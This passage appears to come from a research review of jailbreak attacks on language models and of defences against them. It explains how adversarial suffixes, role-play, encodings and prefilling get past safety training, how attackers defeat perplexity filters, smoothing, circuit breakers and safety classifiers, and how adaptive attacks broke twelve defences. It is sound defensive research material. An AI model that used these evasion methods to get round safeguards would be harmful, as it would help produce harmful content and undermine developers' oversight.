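In all three families, the suffix and TAP results moved in the same direction, while role-play changed little. Some models may be better at refusing under any automated attack. The pattern could also be noise, because there was only one suffix test and the TAP percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 27. The paired models also differ in ways other than reasoning. The ordinary Qwen model specialises in code, and the two Llama models differ in size and come from different developers.

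### What resistance to one kind predicts

Models with very little safety training tend to be weak against every kind of attack, which creates some correlation between the success rates of these two kinds. Across Boreiko and colleagues' ten models, the rank correlation between GCG's and PAIR's success rates within the limit is about 0.56. With ten models, that could be chance, and a good deal of it comes from Vicuna and Starling, which are among the easiest targets for both attacks. Llama 2 7B was one of the two hardest models for PAIR, which succeeded on 2% of requests, but GCG succeeded on 24%, the same as GCG's average across all ten models.

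Training against one kind of attack seems to protect much less against other kinds. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, a popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3, which its developer appears to have trained against such prompts. Encoding requests in Base64 worked about equally well on both (34% and 38%). *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) found a similar pattern on seven small open models. Presenting a request as hypothetical worked 18% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, while ciphers, odd spellings and other disguises worked 56% to 72% of the time. The study's judge counted partial answers as successes and rated only 7.1% of the replies to disguised requests as fully harmful, and nobody has finished checking it against human ratings. The rates are therefore doubtful, and the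 similar rates for disguised requests across models might come from the judge.

Together with the SafeRL result, this suggests that a low success rate for persuasion is poor evidence that a model will resist suffixes or encodings, unless the comparison is with a model that hardly refuses. There is less evidence on whether resistance to suffixes predicts resistance to persuasion, because these studies include no model trained specifically against suffixes.

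Testing techniques separately can also miss combinations that work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* proposes that techniques a model blocks individually can succeed together because the combined input is further from anything in its safety training. Wei and colleagues' results fit this. On Claude v1.3, prefix injection alone never worked, but a combination that included it and Base64 succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 38% for Base64 alone.

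## Training and filtering against such inputs

Training against readable attacks can leave a model vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. In the one pair of models that Ehghaghi and colleagues compared, the suffix attack GCG was more effective after safety reinforcement learning. Other defences target the strings themselves. Each assumes something about why the strings work, so its success or failure is evidence about what causes the weakness. A filter for gibberish can protect a model only if attackers need gibberish, and training on suffixes should help if the main problem is that safety training never covered them.

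### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes don't look like anything people write, so the simplest defence is to reject the most unusual prompts. The usual measure is perplexity, which Boreiko and colleagues also used for their limit. Perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/p over all the tokens in a prompt, where p is the probability a language model gives each token based on the text before it. If every token has a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a ten-token request has that perplexity, and an attacker adds a twenty-token suffix in which every token has a 1 in 20,000 chance. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises to 2,000, so a filter with a limit of 500 would reject it.

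Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the filter's limit at the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests without adversarial strings. The filter caught nearly every GCG prompt on five open models, and a second version that checked prompts in windows of ten tokens caught them all. But the first version flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the second flagged 9%. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many to reject outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to other checks.

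Perplexity responds to form much more than to meaning, which helps explain the false alarms. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237. Misspelling "good" with an extra "d" instead raises it to 1,045.

Attackers soon found ways past the filter. One is to repeat the request, which lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt because repeated text is easy to predict. In the example above, 60 more tokens with a 1 in 2 chance each would bring the perplexity from 2,000 back to 20. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) reports that Liao and Sun broke perplexity detection with this method. *GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on models that accept images, used it too. The filter flagged almost all of its prompts at first, but the attack recovered once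 the prompts included repeated text. A windowed filter should be harder to fool this way, because the repetition doesn't lower the perplexity of the windows that contain the suffix.

Attackers can also try to evade perplexity filters by searching for strings that are both effective and fluent. GCG could not do this well in 2023. When Jain and colleagues added perplexity to its loss, they could get nearly all prompts past the plain filter, but only about 20% past the windowed one. Giving perplexity more weight made the suffixes no more effective than using no suffix. They warned that this might reflect weak search methods rather than a strong defence.

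Better search methods appeared within months. *AutoDAN* (2023), which is not the AutoDAN in the earlier comparisons, describes a gradient method that produces readable strings. All of its strings passed a filter that stopped every GCG string. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a harmless substitute for safety training, in which the goal was to stop a model from writing the word "purple". Perplexity perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts, but after the attack was adapted to the filter, its prompts had lower perplexity than the natural ones.

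Some fluent suffixes may be semantic attacks. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) finds very short suffixes, averaging about three tokens, that can read like the end of an ordinary request. They survive paraphrasing, so they seem to work by their meaning. COLD-Attack, an older method that also favours fluency, kept a 26% success rate behind a perplexity filter, compared with 0% for three other methods, but fell to 1% and 4% under defences that alter the prompt's characters or rewrite it. Its suffixes apparently read well enough to pass the filter but still depend on their exact tokens. A perplexity filter can therefore stop junk strings but may not stop fluent suffixes.

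### Altering the prompt

If an adversarial string depends on its exact tokens, a defender can try to break it by changing the prompt before the model processes it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests without the suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without the suffix. Paraphrasing hardly helped Alpaca, which complied with 95% of requests even without the suffix. The defence removes the suffix's effect but can't make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10% to 15%. An attacker who knows the paraphrasing model can target it as well, and Jain and colleagues found a string that a paraphrasing model turned back into the adversarial suffix.

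Splitting the prompt into unusual tokens reduced GCG's success rate to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco, but it also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that contained no adversarial string from 6% to 11%. Geh and colleagues later used this side effect as an attack.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, made random alteration more reliable by adding a vote. They had found that replacing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix reduced its success rate to below 1%. Their defence works in three steps:

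1. Make N copies of the whole prompt and randomly change some characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and check which replies are harmful.
3. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority.

If each altered copy has probability α of defeating the attack, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the attack fails 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it fails only 37% of the time, slightly less often than with a single copy. The vote therefore strengthens the defence against fragile strings and slightly weakens it against robust ones.

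In tests on 2023 models, smoothing cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Using only two copies of the prompt cut the rates to 14% and 3%. Against PAIR's readable prompts, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, which would be expected if those prompts still work with a few typos.

Robey and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it assumes that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change. This is reasonable for the GCG strings they tested, though attackers can use other strings. An adaptive version of GCG did no better than the ordinary one in their tests, but this is weak evidence of robustness because text searches can easily miss attacks that exist. The short phrases from *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* later got through the defense.

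The defence has the model answer N altered copies of every prompt, and the alterations make the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) raises the same problem and proposes changes that preserve meaning. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the loss by answering the unaltered prompt when the vote finds no harmful majority. As described, this variant would undo the defence. A suffix that works on the unaltered prompt fails on most of the altered copies, so the vote finds no harmful majority and the model answers the original prompt with the suffix intact.

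A third approach, erase-and-check, deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains. If the attacker has added a suffix of up to 20 tokens and the defender tries deleting every number of final tokens up to 20, one of the shortened prompts is the plain request without the suffix, and the classifier only has to recognise that one. This gives a guarantee that holds whatever the suffix contains, but the guarantee is no better than the classifier's accuracy on plain requests. The number of checks grows with the length of text the defender is willing to erase, and grows faster if the string could be anywhere in the prompt.

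None of these defences changes the model. Their success against GCG shows that the strings are fragile and that the model usually refuses again once they are disrupted, but not how extensively safety training changed the model.

### Training on found suffixes

Adding adversarial suffixes to the training data tests more directly for poor input coverage. In 2023, running GCG during training took too much compute for Jain and colleagues, so they used harmful prompts written by people instead. GCG then succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 96% before.

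Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, made training on suffixes affordable by reusing them. At about 20 minutes for each new string, running GCG from scratch at every training step would have taken far too long. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of suffixes, improves a few of them against the current model at each step, and then trains the model on those. The loss has three parts:

−log p(refusal | x) − log(1 − p(target | x)) + (ordinary instruction loss),

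where x is a request with its suffix. The first part makes a refusal more likely, the second makes GCG's affirmative target less likely, and the third is meant to keep the model useful.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, which had been among the hardest models to attack. Training on suffixes mainly made R2D2 more resistant to that kind of attack, and the improvement was smaller against PAIR and other attacks unlike GCG.

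The protection also depended on the layout of the prompt. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by a suffix, so they rearranged the prompt and put worked examples before the request. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that this succeeded 90% of the time without any search, and 100% with a random search added. R2D2's training had protected it against one form of attack but not others, as one would expect if safety training generalises poorly from the forms it has covered.

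R2D2 also made the model less useful, though estimates of how much differ. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of ten, Mazeika and colleagues gave it 6.0, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary Mistral model. A later paper reported 6.0 and 7.6 for the same two models. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests when the chat template was on, as it is in real use, especially requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data. Usefulness scores can miss this problem because researchers had tested R2D2's usefulness without the template and its safety with it.

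### Training on perturbed embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over tokens with small changes to the embeddings of the request. At each training step, they used gradients to find the changes δ that made a harmful reply most likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway:

minimise −log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ).

The training limited each change to between 5% and 10% of the size of a typical embedding. It took about 1/299 of the computation R2D2 needed, and it substantially improved resistance to GCG, PAIR and the other AutoDAN on five small models. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests than R2D2 did.

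It is surprising that this works, because the training contains no suffixes and adding one changes a prompt far more than these small perturbations do. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation by deriving a bound on the damage from text attacks in a simplified model with linear attention. The bound falls as the training perturbations get larger, but it is unclear how far this explains full-sized models. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found that training on suffixes themselves protects against longer ones, with the length covered growing roughly as the square of the training length. The same paper describes MixAT, which adds some real text attacks to the perturbed embeddings with little extra computation.

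Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturbed the activations at four layers deeper in the model. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove the harmful behaviour more thoroughly. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B. "Refusal training" means further training on plain harmful requests to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely.

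| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Most of the improvement against GCG came from refusal training alone, without suffixes or perturbations. This suggests that protecting against unusual strings may not require unusual training data. The extra training penalised whole harmful answers and also made prefilling much less effective, so part of the gain may have come from extending safety training further into the output. Qi and colleagues' safety-recovery training had also reduced GCG's success rate without using suffixes.

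The side effects were small. The final model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak it by hand with readable prompts, although they found it relatively difficult.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to build a defense that didn't depend on anticipating every adversarial input. There are endless ways to ask for a harmful answer, but the model might have to enter similar internal states to write it. If so, a defender could disrupt those states, whatever input produced them.

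The training uses two sets of text. On harmful text, it penalises the new model's activations for pointing the same way as the original model's:

max(0, cosine similarity of new and original activations).

If the original activation is (3, 4), the new model could avoid the penalty with (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original. A second penalty keeps the new activations close to the original ones on harmless text and proper refusals. In many of the harmful examples, Zou and colleagues removed the request and kept only the answer, so that the model would react to what it was writing rather than to how someone had asked. A model with circuit breakers tends to stop or produce nonsense when it begins a harmful answer.

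The table gives their success rates. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B, so its comparison with the ordinary chat version is only approximate.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
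| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and against a multilingual attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against R2D2 and 7.3% against Mistral with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers did much better against the other attacks in the table. They also reduced the success of adversarial images on a LLaVA model by 84%. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate on ordinary requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

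Circuit breakers trained on one category of harm protected models well against attacks in that category, but less well against attacks in unrelated ones. Defenders no longer had to anticipate every kind of input, but they still had to supply examples of every kind of harmful output.

The strongest results weakened under later testing. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the low success rates reported for embedding attacks, because an attacker who can set the vectors freely should nearly always succeed. They changed the optimiser and started from the embeddings of a readable instruction, which raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3. When they checked 20 replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, both rates rose to 100%. The same attack also reached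 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the result is evidence that the original claim was inflated, but not about whether the defence helps.

Text attacks are a fairer test, and some also succeeded. Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG and Huang and colleagues' transferred suffixes each worked on at least half of requests. Schwinn and Geisler also mention reports that people bypassed the defense by breaking up harmful text with spaces.

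Circuit breakers stopped most simple prefilling attacks, so they affected the model more deeply than ordinary safety training. But a suffix could still lead the model to a harmful answer through activations that the training had not disrupted. Either harmful states vary more than Zou and colleagues assumed, or a suffix can keep the model's activations away from the ones that trigger the defence.

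### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. For most of the defences, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks overcame all 12, most with a success rate above 90%. Circuit breakers failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for planted instructions, failed 96% of the time. Of four filters that screen text for such instructions, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

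The earlier figures may be correct, but they measured resistance only to a fixed list of attacks or to a weak, generic search. A near-zero attack success rate on those tests is a poor guide to how a defence will perform once attackers know about it. This also applies to the first reports on smoothing, R2D2 and training on perturbations, although Nasr and colleagues tested none of them. They note that adversarial training has made image models meaningfully robust only when it keeps generating new attacks against the current model, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training. R2D2 and the perturbation methods do generate attacks this way.

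Their results are less informative about junk strings. The successful attacks printed in the paper are readable text, such as fictional pretexts and fake system messages. The paper describes gradient attacks on text as unreliable and recommends other methods. The clearest exception is RPO, a defence that adds an optimised protective prompt. A gradient attack overcame it 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attack that trained a language model to write prompts.

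More than 500 people took part in a contest to break the defences. On a subset of the tasks, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. Their result combines many people's attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an individual attacker would do.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large amounts of computing power, arguing that a defence isn't secure if it fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors. That standard is reasonable for determined attackers, but a defence that fails it may still stop casual misuse, as they acknowledge for filters. Automation is also making adaptive testing easier. The AI agents in *Claudini* wrote search programs that defeated Meta-SecAlign in every test case.

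### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering could protect a model by giving it a chance to notice the harmful request despite the suffix. The evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. In OpenAI's January 2025 experiments, longer reasoning made optimised inputs less effective, but those experiments didn't involve refusals. A later suffix test by Krishna and colleagues gave opposite results in different model families.

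An attacker may also be able to prevent the reasoning. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open OpenAI model that reads a safety policy and a message, reasons about them, and labels the message safe or unsafe. *Claudini* searched for inputs that would make the model end its reasoning stage before it began and then output the "safe" label. The best program written by an agent succeeded on 80% of 40 new harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

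This attack required the model's weights and targeted a classifier rather than a chatbot, but it shows that extra reasoning is a defence only if the input can't switch it off. Struppek and colleagues succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B when they left its reasoning empty, which supports this conclusion.

### Deployed products

A commercial chatbot usually combines a safety-trained model with separate filters on its inputs and outputs. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues called filtering the most widely used defence in production. Outsiders generally see only whether they got an answer, so they can't tell how much of a product's robustness comes from the model's training.

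*AutoDAN* gives a rare breakdown of the share of adversarial strings that got past each stage of defense, for two models that Microsoft's Azure service hosted in 2023. The researchers made the strings, which were fluent, on Vicuna, and they added one of the stages, a perplexity filter, themselves.

| Share of attacks still working after | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 100% |
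| Filter on the prompt | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| The model's own refusals | 66.1% | 29.4% |
| Filter on the response | 58.9% | 28.9% |

With GPT-3.5, the two content filters stopped about twice as many attacks as the model did, but with GPT-4, the model stopped more than twice as many as the filters. The filters were the same or nearly the same, so almost all of the difference between the products came from the models. These figures are old, but they show that a single success rate for a whole product can be misleading.

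An output filter can ignore junk strings because they are in the prompt, while the harmful answer is usually in ordinary language. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found that natural-sounding suffixes got past a perplexity filter more easily than GCG-style ones, but that this advantage disappeared when a classifier called Llama Guard 3 checked the replies. An output filter can still miss an answer if the attacker gets the model to encode it, as Mazeika and colleagues point out. Classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Model Armor, a commercial Google filter, was among those that Nasr and colleagues defeated more than 90% of the time, although their attack had access to the filter's confidence scores.

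Developers also train deployed models against attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks on its Gemini models and used the results to train Gemini 2.5. They found that this training made the model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its general abilities, but they say it is clearly not enough by itself. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. The work concerns instructions planted in emails and documents, so it doesn't directly measure refusals. The tests also left out the extra safeguards in Google's products, so outsiders can't tell from them how often an attack on the full product would succeed.

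Products also differ in how much control they give developers over the start of the model's answer. Anthropic offered prefilling in 2024, and major providers let developers force a model to begin by calling a particular function, which Zou and colleagues point out is much like prefilling. On Llama 3, circuit breakers reduced compliance with harmful requests under forced calls by more than 80%. A provider can also withdraw these features, which would block attacks that use them but wouldn't make the model any better at refusing once its answer has begun.

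Attackers probably have little reason to use optimised strings against commercial products. GCG requires access to the model's weights and, by default, about 256,000 model evaluations to produce one suffix, and filters can easily spot its strings. Nasr and colleagues write that skilled people still routinely find jailbreaks by trial and error where automated attacks fail. That observation covers contests and public demonstrations, though, and attackers who succeed in private have no reason to publish their prompts. Only the companies that run these systems have the records to count how often optimised strings appear in real use.
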